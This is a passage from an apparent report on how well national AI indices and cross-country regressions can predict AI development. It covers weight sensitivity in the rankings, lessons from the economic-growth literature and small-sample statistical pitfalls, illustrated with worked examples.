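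Two correlated dimensions can both be necessary, as chips and researchers may be. If research drives the other dimensions, lowering its weight because it correlates with them would be a mistake. We cannot tell from the correlations alone whether either is the case, but they do show that a reader cannot take "research counts for 26 per cent" at face value.

### Changing the weights

Campello and colleagues compared rankings using the Kendall tau distance, the share of country pairs that appear in opposite orders in two rankings. It is 0 for identical rankings, 1 for exactly reversed rankings and about 0.5 on average for two random rankings. With 62 countries there are 1,891 pairs.

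They first kept Tortoise's weights and corrected for the overlap using the Choquet integral, a way of combining scores that can treat two dimensions as partly the same. For an overlapping pair, their version amounts to the usual weighted sum plus a bonus:

bonus = ½ × strength of overlap × gap between the two scores

A country that scores 80 on both research and commercial ventures gets no bonus, but one that scores 80 on one and 40 on the other does, because the formula partly offsets a low score on something that the high score already covers. Campello and colleagues used two methods to estimate how strongly the two scores overlap, which gave 0.03 and 0.19, so the bonus would be 0.6 or 3.9 points. The milder correction produced a ranking at a distance of 0.21 from Tortoise's, and the stronger one a distance of 0.29.

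Next, they replaced Tortoise's weights with random ones many times, ranking the countries each time. They combined the results into a consensus ranking, which places one country above another if it ranked higher in more than half of the draws. The distance between Tortoise's ranking and the consensus was about 0.30, so the two ordered roughly 570 pairs of countries differently. The typical distance between Tortoise's ranking and the ranking from a single draw was slightly smaller, about 0.25.

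Completely random weights are a harsh test, since they allow government strategy to count for more than research. Campello and colleagues therefore ran a version that kept Tortoise's order of importance, from research first to government strategy last, and varied only the sizes of the weights. The distance was still 0.26. The table shows where Tortoise's top ten ended up, and a dash marks countries that fell out of it. The overlap column uses the milder correction, and the last two columns use ordinary weighted sums.

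| Country | Tortoise's ranking | Corrected for overlap | Random weights | Random weights in Tortoise's order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| China | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Singapore | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| United Kingdom | 4 | 4 | 7 | 4 |
| Canada | 5 | 6 | 6 | 7 |
| South Korea | 6 | 5 | 4 | 9 |
| Israel | 7 | 8 | – | 5 |
| Germany | 8 | 7 | 5 | 8 |
| Switzerland | 9 | 9 | – | 6 |
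| Finland | 10 | 10 | 8 | – |

The United States and China stayed first and second in every version. If one country scores higher than another on every dimension, no set of positive weights can reverse their order, and the two leaders are close to that position against everyone else. South Korea could rank anywhere from fourth to ninth, depending on the weights. The choice of weights therefore has little effect on the top two places, which few people dispute, but a large effect on who comes next, which most forecasters are trying to predict.

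Very small changes in weights can reorder countries. Campello and colleagues raised Tortoise's weight on infrastructure from 0.11 to 0.12, lowered its weight on operating environment from 0.06 to 0.05, and left the rest alone. Canada and South Korea swapped places. Tortoise could hardly justify choosing 0.11 over 0.12, so its ranking is no real evidence of which of the two countries was ahead.

Campello and colleagues present their consensus rankings as more robust than Tortoise's. The consensus rankings do lie closer to the random draws, at a typical distance of about 0.1, but this is nearly guaranteed because they were built from the same draws. A ranking in the middle of many possible weightings is also no more likely to be correct than one based on good weights. The study varied only the weights and the aggregation method, and kept Tortoise's indicators, rescaling and treatment of missing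 data.

### Other choices that move countries

*Global Index on Responsible AI* (Adeleke, Adams and colleagues, 2026) scores how well 135 countries govern AI, so it is no guide to who will build it. But it includes an independent audit that recalculated the ranking in 47 ways, varying the rescaling, the weights and the method of combining scores. Norway ranked first throughout the reported range. The United States ranked 27th, with a range of 21st to 33rd, and China ranked 42nd, with a range of 40th to 72nd. Even among the simpler, linear methods, about a third of countries moved by more than ten places.

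The biggest changes came from replacing ordinary averages with geometric ones, which multiply scores instead of adding them. With equal weights, Country F from the earlier example beats Country G by 55 to 50 on an ordinary average. On a geometric average they tie at 49, because F's weak compute score counts against it more. A country with 100 on research and 0 on compute would get 50 on an ordinary average and 0 on a geometric one.

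In an index that adds up its indicators, strength in one area can make up for any weakness in another. This matters more for forecasts of AI development than for most uses of an index, because such an index cannot represent a strict requirement. A country that cannot obtain enough chips, for example, cannot train a frontier model, however many articles its researchers publish.

Index-makers also change their methods between editions, and readers can mistake the resulting shifts in rank for real changes in countries' AI capacity. France was outside the top ten of the Global AI Index in 2023 and sixth in 2025, according to Comland's *Global AI Index 2025* (2025). In between, Tortoise expanded the index from 62 countries to 83 and added new indicators (Security Informed, 2024). Some of France's rise may be real, since Mistral grew quickly in those years, but the rankings cannot show how much.

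Stanford's tool has the same problem. *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool 2025* (Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues, 2025) describes a release with a streamlined set of indicators and data up to 2024. AI Spectrum India's *India Ranks Third in Global AI Vibrancy Index* reported that India had climbed from seventh place to third, with a score of 21.59, but the previous release had put India fourth, with a higher score of 25.54.

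Dividing by population changes the order even more. In Stanford's 2023 data, the United States leads the absolute ranking with 70 points to China's 40. Per person, Luxembourg leads with 47, followed by Singapore with 44 and the United States with 27. The absolute scores also partly adjust for size, because several indicators, such as the concentration of AI talent among LinkedIn members, are already rates. On Stanford's absolute index of economic competitiveness, Luxembourg scores 26.3, close to China's 27.1.

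Rankings built for different purposes can have different leaders. Fierce Network's *The FNTV 2026 Global AI Economy Index* (2026) ranks China first and the United States tenth because it is meant to measure how well countries turn AI into productive economic capability. That is closer to adoption than to development, which a headline about a "global AI index" would not make clear.

### What index-makers say in their defence

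Index-makers can reply that a ranking describes a country's AI ecosystem and does not forecast. Fattorini and colleagues define AI vibrancy as the level of activity, development and impact of AI in a country, which describes the present. They also acknowledge that the ranking depends heavily on the weights and that slight adjustments can significantly change the order outside the top few. Only 9 points separate the United Kingdom in third place from Singapore in tenth, and the United Arab Emirates leads France by 0.18 points. In Stanford HAI's *Global AI Power Rankings* (2024), the institute's director of research, Vanessa Parli, presents the adjustable weights as a distinctive strength of the tool.

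This defence excuses the circularity, because a description of a country's AI ecosystem ought to include the models its developers have built. It also makes subjective weights easier to accept, because people can reasonably disagree about what makes an ecosystem strong and move the sliders to match their views.

Instability is a problem even if a ranking is meant only to describe the present. If Canada and South Korea change places when two weights move by 0.01, "Canada is fifth" is a poor description as well as a poor forecast. It would be more honest to give a range, such as "between fifth and ninth", and Adeleke and colleagues show that an index-maker can publish one for every country. Double counting is also a problem for a description, because it leads readers to misunderstand what the score measures.

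The defence is also hard to reconcile with how some makers use their own rankings. An early edition of the Global AI Index, covering 54 countries, came with a prediction that China would overtake the United States in five to ten years, according to South China Morning Post's *Second-place China to overtake the US in global AI race*. Taieb and colleagues offer the French index to investors as a roadmap to emerging opportunities. Fattorini and colleagues say that their innovation sub-index identifies countries with the infrastructure to support future progress. These are claims about the future, so readers can reasonably ask for evidence that the scores predict it.

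A purely descriptive index has no right weights because there is no outcome to check it against. For a forecast, researchers can use outcome data to help set the weights and to find out when they are wrong. The French agency took this approach with investment deals, as economists had done for decades with economic growth.

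## What happened when economists tested their predictors of growth?

Economists who study growth have far more countries to compare than forecasters of AI do. National accounts for many countries begin around 1960, so by the 1990s researchers could compare about three decades of growth in roughly a hundred countries. They looked for national characteristics that correlated with faster growth and found many. Testing whether those findings held up took two more decades.

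### From one equation to 145 predictors

Robert Barro's *Economic Growth in a Cross Section of Countries* (1991) set the pattern for predicting each country's average growth rate over several decades from conditions such as its income at the start. One of the first predictors Barro identified was primary school enrolment in 1960, and other economists soon added their own. In *Growth Econometrics* (2004), Durlauf, Johnson and Temple counted 145 predictors in published work and sorted them into 43 theories. For every theory, at least one study had found a statistically significant predictor, which usually means that its coefficient was at least two standard errors from zero.

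Durlauf and colleagues had usable data for 102 countries. Least squares cannot separate the effects of more predictors than there are countries, so nobody could test all 145 predictors in one equation. Each study included only a handful.

Economic theory gave little help with the choice. Durlauf and colleagues call growth theories "openended" because one theory rarely rules out another. Institutions and geography, for example, may both matter for growth. An equation can include or omit each of the 43 theories, which gives about 8.8 trillion combinations. Economists who agreed on a theory could still disagree about how to measure it. To measure efficient government, say, they could use a score for bureaucracy or a score for corruption.

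With so much freedom, researchers can easily pick out a striking result. In *Determinants of economic growth*, Bruns and Ioannidis (2020) cite evidence that articles in the top economics journals contain too few results just short of statistical significance, which suggests that some researchers adjusted their equations until their results were significant. A significant coefficient in one published equation was therefore weak evidence that the predictor mattered.

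### Extreme bounds analysis

The economist Edward Leamer proposed a strict check in 1983, and Levine and Renelt applied it to growth in *A Sensitivity Analysis of Cross-Country Growth Regressions* (1992). To test one predictor by extreme bounds analysis, they worked as follows:

1. They chose variables that every equation would include: initial income, the share of GDP that goes to investment, secondary school enrolment and population growth.
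2. They added the predictor under test, such as inflation.
3. They added up to three more variables from a pool of seven. There are 63 ways to choose one, two or three variables from seven.
4. For each equation, they calculated the coefficient on the tested predictor minus two standard errors, and the same coefficient plus two standard errors.
5. The lowest of all these numbers was the lower bound and the highest was the upper bound. They called the predictor robust if both bounds had the same sign and fragile if they did not.

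Compute fails this kind of test in the example of five invented countries from the start of this report. With compute alone in the equation, its coefficient was −4.2 and the standard error 1.7, so the range of two standard errors either side runs from −7.6 to −0.8. With talent added, compute's coefficient was −1.0 and the standard error 2.0, which gives a range from −5.0 to 3.0. The extreme bounds are −7.6 and 3.0, so compute is fragile because the bounds have opposite signs.

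Levine and Renelt found that the investment share and initial income were robust predictors of growth, but almost all the others they tested were fragile. *Nonlinearities and Robustness in Growth Regressions* (Minier, 2007) also lists secondary school enrolment as robust, but Durlauf and colleagues do not. Minier reports that all of the more than 30 other variables were fragile, including measures of trade, taxes, government spending, inflation and political stability.

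Levine and Renelt found a robust correlation between investment and growth, but causation could run in either direction. They averaged the investment rate over the same period in which they measured growth, and companies may invest more because an economy is growing fast.

Many economists concluded that they had learned nothing from growth regressions, but the test has weaknesses. According to Durlauf and colleagues' summary, Hoover and Perez (2004) found that it often labels predictors fragile when they do affect growth, and sometimes passes predictors that don't. Durlauf and colleagues also note that the test suits only a very cautious policymaker, who would adopt a policy only if even the least favourable equation showed a benefit.

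### Nearly four million regressions

Sala-i-Martin (1997), in *I Just Ran Four Million Regressions*, objected that a predictor could fail because of a single regression out of thousands. Many growth variables measure similar things, so with enough combinations, one will almost certainly flip the predictor's sign.

Sala-i-Martin collected 63 variables from the literature and included three of them in every equation: income, life expectancy and primary school enrolment, all in 1960. He set the investment rate aside at first, which left 59 predictors to test. He tested each one with every possible trio of the other 58 as controls, which took 30,856 regressions per predictor and about 1.8 million in all. Repeating this with investment in every equation brought the total to nearly four million. He limited the equations to seven predictors because his computer ran about 2,000 regressions a minute,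 and larger combinations would have taken decades.

His own test uses all the regressions instead of the two most extreme. From each regression's coefficient and standard error, he calculated the probability that the true coefficient was on a given side of zero. For example, if an estimate is two standard errors above zero, the probability that the true value is positive is about 98 per cent. He then averaged these probabilities over the 30,856 regressions, giving more weight to equations that fitted the growth data better. A predictor passed if the average was at least 95 per cent.

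Twenty-one of the 59 predictors passed this test, but only one passed extreme bounds analysis. The table compares the two tests for five variables, including initial income, which he tested separately.

| Predictor | Lower bound | Upper bound | Regressions in which it was significant | Average probability on one side of zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confucian share of population | 0.004 | 0.127 | 100% | 100.0% |
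| Income in 1960 | −0.034 | 0.001 | 99.98% | 100.0% |
| Equipment investment | −0.040 | 0.527 | 99.97% | 100.0% |
| Revolutions and coups | −0.038 | 0.036 | 2.8% | 99.5% |
| Higher education enrolment | −0.183 | 0.232 | 0.01% | 57.9% |

Initial income failed extreme bounds analysis even though it was significant in all but seven of 32,509 regressions. The investment rate also failed, despite being significant in 97 per cent of them. Levine and Renelt had found both variables robust using different data and different fixed variables, so whether a predictor counted as robust depended on those choices.

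The table also shows a flaw in Sala-i-Martin's method. Revolutions and coups passed his test although they were significant in fewer than 3 per cent of regressions. He explains that a few equations that fitted very well received nearly all the weight. With equal weights, the average probability falls from 99.5 per cent to about 70 per cent.

The only predictor that passed both tests was the Confucian share of a country's population. Its average coefficient implies that a wholly Confucian country would grow 6.8 percentage points a year faster than one with no Confucians, which is hard to believe as an effect of religion. Sala-i-Martin notes that the share is zero in most countries, and that the main exceptions are the East Asian economies that grew exceptionally fast. The variable marked those few successes, as any variable that is high only in the United States and China would in a study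 of AI. Such a marker improves the fit of almost any equation, so changing the control variables does little to reveal the problem.

Two of Sala-i-Martin's other choices affect how to read his results. He left out scores for corruption and bureaucracy that were available only for 1985, because a poor economy may have caused bad government as easily as the reverse. And when he added the investment rate to every equation, revolutions and wars no longer passed his test. They may have slowed growth by discouraging investment, and if so, controlling for investment removes the effect a researcher is looking for.

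### Bayesian model averaging

Sala-i-Martin's averages had no firm basis in statistical theory. Bayesian model averaging keeps the idea of using many equations but follows the rules of probability. A researcher gives each equation, or model, a probability before looking at the data, often the same for all, and then updates it:

probability of a model given the data = (support from the data × prior probability) / (sum of the same product over all models)

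A predictor's posterior inclusion probability is the sum of these updated probabilities over every model that contains it. A value of 90 per cent means that those models together account for 90 per cent of the total probability.

The calculation needs a measure of support. Ciccone and Jarociński (2009), in *Determinants of Economic Growth*, give the formula behind one influential study, by Sala-i-Martin, Doppelhofer and Miller (2004):

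support is proportional to N^(−k/2) × SSE^(−N/2)

Here N is the number of countries, k is the number of predictors in the model, and SSE is the sum of the model's squared errors. A closer fit raises a model's support, and each additional predictor lowers it.

The five invented countries are enough for an example with three models, each with a prior probability of one third.

| Model | Sum of squared misses | Probability given the data | Coefficient on compute |
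|---|---|---|---|
| Compute only | 87.6 | 5.4% | −4.2 |
| Talent only | 33.6 | 59.4% | 0 (left out) |
| Compute and talent | 30.0 | 35.2% | −1.0 |

The model with both predictors fits best, but only slightly better than talent alone, and the formula penalises the extra predictor. Talent appears in the second and third models, so its inclusion probability is 59.4 + 35.2 = 94.6 per cent. Compute appears in the first and third, so its probability is 5.4 + 35.2 = 40.6 per cent. Each predictor started at 67 per cent, because two of the three models contained it, so the data raised the probability for talent and lowered it for compute. The averaged coefficient on compute is (0.054 × −4.2) + (0.352 × −1.0), or about −0.6.

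The 2004 study had 67 candidate predictors and 88 countries. Those predictors can be combined into nearly 150 billion billion possible models, so researchers use a computer to sample the ones with the most support. In their preferred version, Sala-i-Martin, Doppelhofer and Miller assumed in advance that a model would contain about seven predictors. Each candidate therefore began with a probability of 7 in 67, or about 10 per cent, of being included, and they called a predictor robust if the data raised that probability.

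The method seemed to show that growth regressions could identify robust predictors after all. An earlier study by Fernández, Ley and Steel (2001) found four predictors with inclusion probabilities above 90 per cent: initial income, life expectancy, equipment investment and, once again, the Confucian share of the population.

### When the income data changed

Most of this research took its growth rates from the Penn World Table, a dataset that makes incomes comparable across countries. Its compilers periodically revise it to correct errors and add better data on national accounts and prices. Ciccone and Jarociński repeated the 2004 analysis with three successive versions, keeping the years and the 67 candidate predictors the same. The accompanying table gives some of the inclusion probabilities, in per cent.

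| Predictor | Version 6.0 | Version 6.1 | Version 6.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income in 1960 | 69 | 100 | 100 |
| Primary schooling in 1960 | 79 | 99 | 100 |
| Price of investment goods | 77 | 98 | 2 |
| Share of land in the tropics | 57 | 70 | 5 |
| Location in East Asia | 83 | 78 | 33 |
| Confucian share of population | 20 | 12 | 83 |
| Fertility in the 1960s | 3 | 12 | 91 |
| Malaria in the 1960s | 26 | 2 | 2 |

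Income and schooling held up as predictors of growth, but many others did not, even though growth rates in versions 6.1 and 6.2 of the data had a correlation of 0.93. Of the 23 predictors that were robust under at least one of those versions, 13 were robust under only one. The economist Jeffrey Sachs had already used the malaria result to estimate what the disease costs poor countries.

The formula for support explains much of this. With 88 countries, it raises the sum of a model's squared misses to the power of −44, so a revision that makes the sum 1.5 per cent smaller nearly doubles the model's support. With five countries, the same improvement would raise support by only 4 per cent. Ciccone and Jarociński illustrate the problem with one-predictor models. With version 6.1, the number of years a country had been open to trade accounted for 33 per cent of the variation in growth and had an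 inclusion probability of 84 per cent. The sixth-best predictor accounted for 25 per cent of the variation, but its probability was only 0.6 per cent. With version 6.2, the probability for years of openness fell to 3 per cent, and the probability for location in East Asia rose from 6 to 97 per cent.

Ciccone and Jarociński also tested whether a smaller revision would have changed the results less. They created 30 artificial datasets by slightly changing the growth rates in version 6.1, keeping a correlation of about 0.98 with the original. Nearly half of the 67 candidate predictors were robust in at least one of these datasets but not in another. Grouping similar variables, such as those related to government spending, did not remove the problem. They concluded that the errors in income data were too large for a method that begins with no view about which predictors matter.

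### Stable answers that say little

Other economists replied that the problem came largely from how researchers had set up the averaging. Feldkircher and Zeugner (2011), in *Replicating The Impact of Data Revisions on the Robustness of Growth Determinants*, used the same 79 countries throughout, because the number of countries had fallen from 88 to 84 and then 79 between versions of the data. They also changed how strongly the method pulls coefficients towards zero. Earlier studies had fixed this pull at almost nothing, which concentrates the probability on a few models with the best fit. Feldkircher and Zeugner estimated its strength from the data, which spreads the probability over more models when the data are noisy.

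They measured instability by dividing each predictor's highest inclusion probability across the three versions by its lowest, then averaging this ratio over all predictors. The average was 43 with the original method, 19 when each version covered the same countries, and 5 when the flexible pull was added. These figures are rough because the replication used 5,000 simulation draws, compared with 80 million in the main article.

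Rockey and Temple (2016), in *Growth econometrics for agnostics and true believers*, instead proposed being less agnostic about which predictors to include. Their models always include initial income and indicators for a country's region, whatever the data suggest. Bruns and Ioannidis report that this also makes the results much more stable across versions of the data.

Both remedies spread the inclusion probabilities for predictors of growth between 1960 and 1996 so evenly that few predictors stood out, a result known as "robust ambiguity". The results no longer changed with each revision, but they gave researchers little reason to prefer one predictor to another. The sharp rankings in earlier studies had therefore come partly from the method's settings.

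### Different decades, different predictors

Nearly all of these studies covered the years from 1960 to the 1990s. Bruns and Ioannidis tested whether the same predictors mattered later. They collected 37 variables for 63 countries, measured each one at the start of a period, and compared overlapping periods of 20 and 35 years between 1960 and 2010. They used both remedies, the flexible pull and the fixed variables, to reduce the chance that errors in the income data caused any change they found.

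Five of the 37 variables were in every model, and the other 32 each began with an inclusion probability of about 22 per cent. For growth from 1960 to 1995, only one predictor, whether a country was landlocked, rose above that level. For 1965 to 2000, none did. For 1975 to 2010, nine did. Population was the highest at 82 per cent, and the others included university education, fertility and the investment share.

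The investment share was the predictor that Levine and Renelt had found robust. Its inclusion probability rose in the later 35-year periods, but its average coefficient became negative. This may be partly because Bruns and Ioannidis measured investment at the start of each period, while Levine and Renelt averaged it over the whole period. Someone who had relied on the earlier coefficient to forecast growth after 1975 could have got even the direction of the relationship wrong.

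The results also depended on the length of the period studied. Religion seemed to matter for growth over 20 years but not over 35. In the most recent 20-year period, 1990 to 2010, education and demography mattered most.

Better data in later years could have produced some of these changes. Bruns and Ioannidis doubt that this explains everything, because the predictors that gained importance included land area, which statisticians could already measure accurately in 1960. Rankings were also more alike in neighbouring periods than in distant ones, as one would expect if the causes of growth changed slowly. This evidence is suggestive at best, and the study cannot identify what changed. The 1960s may simply have been an unusual decade, with many countries newly independent and the Cold War under way.

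### Outliers, and countries that work differently

A cross-country regression assumes that the same equation applies to every country. The economist Arnold Harberger questioned this in 1987 by asking what Thailand, the Dominican Republic, Zimbabwe, Greece and Bolivia had in common that justified putting them in one regression.

A few unusual countries can distort the result for all the others. Sturm and de Haan (2005), in *Determinants of Long-term Growth*, looked for such outliers in Sala-i-Martin's data. Their method finds the half of the countries that one equation can fit most closely and flags any country that lies far from that equation. With the three basic predictors (income, life expectancy and primary schooling), it flagged Botswana, Guyana, Hong Kong, Singapore and South Korea. Dropping these five from the 103 countries hardly changed the coefficients on these predictors.

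The other predictors were more sensitive. Sturm and de Haan added them to the basic equation one at a time, rechecking for outliers each time. Growth in a country's terms of trade (the price of its exports relative to its imports) had a coefficient less than half a standard error from zero with all countries included, and three standard errors from zero without the outliers. Inflation, coups and several others also became significant, and no predictor lost its significance. When they combined this method with a version of Sala-i-Martin's many regressions, the Confucian share dropped off their list of the most important predictors, though they also used fewer control variables in that test.

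Dropping outliers is a reasonable way to describe a typical country, but it can discard the most important cases. Three of the five outliers, Hong Kong, Singapore and South Korea, were among the fast-growing economies that researchers wanted to explain. An outlier may be a data error or a country where growth works differently. Temple (2000), in *Growth Regressions and What the Textbooks Don't Tell You*, therefore argues that researchers should tackle outliers, differences between countries and the choice of variables together.

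Minier tested whether effects vary between countries in a regular way by repeating Levine and Renelt's procedure on their data, but allowing a predictor's effect to depend on its level or on the country's income. Three fragile variables became robust when the effect could vary with the predictor's level, four when it could vary with income, and five when she used only the poorer 75 per cent of countries. Most of the variables that became robust were measures of taxes and government spending, which were associated with slower growth, mainly in poorer countries.

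Some of the fragility that Levine and Renelt found may therefore have come from fitting one straight line to very different countries. But extra flexibility also gives a predictor more ways to pass the test, and Minier says she chose her income cut-offs arbitrarily. Durlauf and colleagues add that flexible equations need large samples, and growth researchers rarely have more than a hundred countries.

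### Three thousand counties

Counties provide a much larger sample than countries. Higgins, Young and Levy (2010), in *Robust correlates of county-level growth in the United States*, applied extreme bounds analysis to income growth in 3,058 American counties from 1970 to 1998. They tested 11 predictors, running more than 9,000 regressions for each, and found that seven were robust. Counties grew faster if they were poorer at the start or had more university graduates or more people working in finance or entertainment. They grew more slowly if more people worked for federal or local government or had not finished secondary school.

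Sample size explains part of the contrast with Levine and Renelt. Other things equal, standard errors shrink with the square root of the number of observations, so 3,058 counties give standard errors about five and a half times smaller than a hundred countries do. The resulting ranges are narrower and less likely to include zero. American counties also share a currency, a federal government and consistent statistics, which makes it more plausible that one equation fits them all.

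But the comparison is not entirely fair, because Higgins and colleagues discarded every estimate that was not statistically significant before they looked for the bounds, which makes their test easier to pass than Levine and Renelt's. They also chose predictors that had already looked important in their earlier study of the same counties. Even so, four of the 11 failed, including the share of people with a high school diploma and no further education. A relationship found among American counties also may not hold among countries, which differ in laws, institutions and export controls as well.

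### Lessons for testing national predictors

The growth literature suggests several precautions for anyone who uses national statistics to predict an outcome:

- Measure each predictor before the period in which the outcome occurs.
- Publish the range of estimates from many reasonable equations, and state which variables every equation includes.
- Check whether a predictor merely marks the few countries that succeeded, by seeing what happens without them.
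- Avoid controlling for something that the predictor itself may cause, unless the aim is to isolate its direct effect.
- Repeat the analysis with revised data for the same countries, and then with a later period.
- Allow effects to differ between groups of countries only if the sample is large enough to estimate the differences.
- Accept that the data may be unable to separate the candidates, and report that as a result.

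## How much can a few dozen countries tell us?

Growth economists struggled to find robust predictors with about a hundred countries. Stanford's Global AI Vibrancy Tool covers 36, and at most a handful of those have developers near the frontier. Simple arithmetic gives an idea of what a regression on such data could establish.

### More indicators than countries

In the example of five invented countries, a model with four predictors and an intercept has five coefficients, enough to fit the five lags exactly even if the predictors are random numbers.

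The 2024 edition of Stanford's tool has 42 indicators. An equation that includes all of them has 43 coefficients, counting the intercept, which must be estimated from only 36 countries. Infinitely many sets of coefficients fit the data perfectly. Some associate more supercomputers with a shorter lag and others with a longer one, and the data provide no basis for choosing between them.

Researchers can avoid this by using a few indicators at a time, but then they have to choose which. The number of ways to pick four indicators from 42 is:

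(42 × 41 × 40 × 39) / (4 × 3 × 2 × 1) = 111,930

If the outcome were random noise that followed a bell curve and had nothing to do with any indicator, each four-variable equation would still have a 5 per cent chance of passing the usual significance test, so about 5,600 would pass on average. About 21 would account for more than half of the variation between countries. Anyone who published one of those 21 alone would appear to have a strong result.

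The tool's 2025 edition scores countries on 23 indicators, according to AI Spectrum India, few enough that a regression on all of them across 36 countries has a unique solution. But the regression estimates 24 coefficients, including the intercept, which leaves only 12 degrees of freedom, the spare information for judging how far the equation misses. Even if all 23 indicators were unrelated to the outcome, they would account for about 66 per cent of its variation on average (23 divided by 35).

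Some of the 36 values are also filled in rather than measured. When a country has no figure for an indicator, Fattorini and colleagues use that year's median. If nine countries lacked data, all nine would get the same value, and a regression would treat them as nine separate observations.

### What overlapping predictors cost

Using fewer predictors doesn't help much if they are highly correlated. The variance inflation factor measures how much this correlation increases the variance of each coefficient estimate, and it is easy to derive for two predictors.

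With one predictor in the equation, the variance of its coefficient (the square of the standard error) is:

variance = typical squared miss / variation in the predictor

Here the variation is the sum of squared distances from the predictor's average. A predictor that hardly varies between countries gives an imprecise coefficient.

Now take research as the predictor and add commercial ventures as a control. Only the differences in research that commercial ventures do not already predict can help to estimate its separate effect. If the correlation between the two is r, commercial ventures predict a share r² of the variation in research and leave 1 − r². The variance becomes:

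variance = typical squared miss / (variation in the predictor × (1 − r²))

Dividing this by the earlier formula gives the factor by which the overlap raises the variance:

variance inflation factor = 1 / (1 − r²)

Campello and colleagues found a correlation of 0.856 between the research and commercial dimensions of the Global AI Index. In a regression with these two predictors, the correlation multiplies the variance of each coefficient by 1 / (1 − 0.856²), or about 3.7, compared with uncorrelated predictors. The standard errors become about 1.9 times as large. To recover the lost precision, researchers would need 3.7 times as many countries. The index covers 62, so they would need about 230, more than the 193 members of the United Nations.

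The variance inflation factor measures how much correlation between predictors would increase a coefficient's variance if the prediction errors stayed the same size. In the five-country example, compute and talent had a correlation of 0.8, which gives a factor of 2.8 and would make the standard error on compute 1.7 times as large. The standard error rose only from 1.7 to 2.0, because adding talent also made the prediction errors smaller.

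Adding controls usually increases the overlap among predictors. Based on Campello and colleagues' correlations, talent, development and commercial ventures together predict 84 per cent of the variation in research. The variance inflation factor for research is then about 6.2, which makes the standard error of its coefficient 2.5 times as large as it would be if research were uncorrelated with the other three.

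Some analysts drop a predictor when its variance inflation factor exceeds five or ten. The remaining coefficients then look more precise, but they absorb part of the dropped predictor's effect, as the coefficient on compute did when talent was missing from the equation.

### An adoption study with 114 countries

A larger sample does not solve the problem if the predictors overlap strongly enough. In the adoption study by Murugan and colleagues, the exposure of a country's jobs to AI predicted its use of Claude until they controlled for income and the mix of jobs. They ran the same test on usage data from two other companies. The table gives the coefficient on exposure, with its standard error in brackets. The units differ between rows, so only coefficients in the same row can be compared.

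| Measure of AI use | Countries | Exposure alone | With income and white-collar share | Variation explained without exposure | Variation explained with exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude use per working-age person | 114 | 10.6 (0.5) | 0.06 (2.0) | 86.3% | 86.3% |
| Rank in ChatGPT use per person | 88 | 5.2 (0.2) | −0.6 (0.7) | 90.8% | 90.9% |
| Share of people using generative AI | 106 | 204 (17) | −12 (51) | 67.0% | 67.1% |

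ChatGPT use and overall generative AI use follow the same pattern as Claude use, and for both the coefficient on exposure even changes sign.

The variance inflation factor accounts for much of this. Income and the white-collar share together predict 93 per cent of the variation in exposure, which gives a factor of about 14 and makes the standard error 3.7 times as large as it would be if exposure were uncorrelated with them. In the Claude regression the standard error rose 4.4-fold, though the two calculations cover slightly different sets of countries. The strong overlap is unsurprising because Murugan and colleagues calculated exposure and the white-collar share from the same employment statistics.

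Even 114 countries are too few to separate exposure from income and office work, so an estimate of 0.06 doesn't show that exposure is irrelevant. Two standard errors either side of that estimate gives a range from −3.9 to 4.0. If two countries' exposure differs by 0.10, the more exposed one might use Claude 59 per cent less than the other, or two and a half times as much.

Murugan and colleagues also recalculated exposure from two other sets of scores and got almost the same ranking of countries, with rank correlations of 0.99. Their measure of exposure is therefore robust to the choice of scores, but it could still be a fragile predictor.

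Adding a control can also reverse a finding. Garg, Crosta and Baier (2026), in *Global Automation Atlas*, estimated which work tasks firms could automate in 124 countries. In countries with more informal employment, machines would replace workers rather than assist them in a larger share of the automatable tasks. When Garg and colleagues adjusted for GDP per person, more informal employment went with a smaller share instead.

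They could also check their scores on countries left out of the estimation. In 19 of 23 European countries, adding the scores improved predictions of how many firms used AI. A similar test for frontier models would be much harder, because a forecaster has only one or two successful countries to leave out.

### Two successes among 36 countries

Suppose that two of 36 countries have reached the frontier and that ten of the 36 share some irrelevant trait. One of the successful countries has the trait with probability 10/36. If it does, nine of the remaining 35 countries have it, so the probability that both successful countries do is:

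10/36 × 9/35 = 0.07

Of 42 irrelevant traits of this kind, both successful countries will have about three on average (42 × 0.07). If the traits are unrelated to each other, there is a 96 per cent chance that both countries have at least one. Numerical indicators have the same problem, since there is a 7 per cent chance that both countries rank in the top ten on an irrelevant indicator.

The problem depends heavily on the number of successes, which in turn depends on the lag that a forecaster accepts.

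| Successful countries, out of 36 | Chance that all of them share an irrelevant trait held by ten | Expected number among 42 such traits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.28 | 11.7 |
| 2 | 0.07 | 3.0 |
| 3 | 0.02 | 0.7 |
| 6 | 0.0001 | 0.005 |

By Microsoft's figures, counting six successes means including countries that are almost eight months behind the frontier. A trait that all six share might help a country get that close without helping it reach the frontier.

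With only two successes among 36 countries, even a true cause could not pass a strict test. The best possible evidence would be a trait that both successful countries have and the other 34 lack. An irrelevant trait held by two countries would match them by luck with a probability of 2/36 × 1/35, or 0.0016. That is well below the usual threshold of 0.05 for a single trait, but a researcher who has tried 42 traits should use a stricter one. The simplest correction divides 0.05 by 42, which gives a threshold of 0.0012 that no trait can meet.

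Real countries share many traits that nobody would consider causes. The United States and China hold two of the five permanent seats on the United Nations Security Council, and France and Britain, which are on Microsoft's list of near-frontier countries, hold two more. A permanent seat would probably be a strong predictor in a regression because it marks states that were large or powerful in the mid-twentieth century, but gaining one would not help Canada train a better model.

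A common, though disputed, rule of thumb is to have about ten successes per predictor for a yes-or-no outcome. Microsoft's list has seven countries, too few by this rule for even one predictor.

### When a predictor fits too well

For a yes-or-no outcome, researchers usually replace the straight line with logistic regression, which estimates the probability of success with the kind of S-shaped curve that Epoch AI fits to benchmark scores:

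probability of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−b × (predictor − midpoint)))

The software looks for the slope b and the midpoint that make the observed results most likely.

If success in the example of five countries means a lag of ten months or less, countries C, D and E succeed and A and B fail. The three that succeed each have at least 300,000 H100-equivalents and the two that fail have fewer, so compute separates the groups perfectly. With the curve's midpoint at 250,000, the combined probability of these five results is 24 per cent at a slope of 1, 85 per cent at a slope of 5 and 99 per cent at a slope of 10. A steeper curve always fits better, so there is no best estimate of the slope. The software stops at an arbitrary point and usually reports a huge coefficient with an even larger standard error. An analyst who checks only for statistical significance would then discard compute as a predictor,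 even though it classified all five countries correctly.

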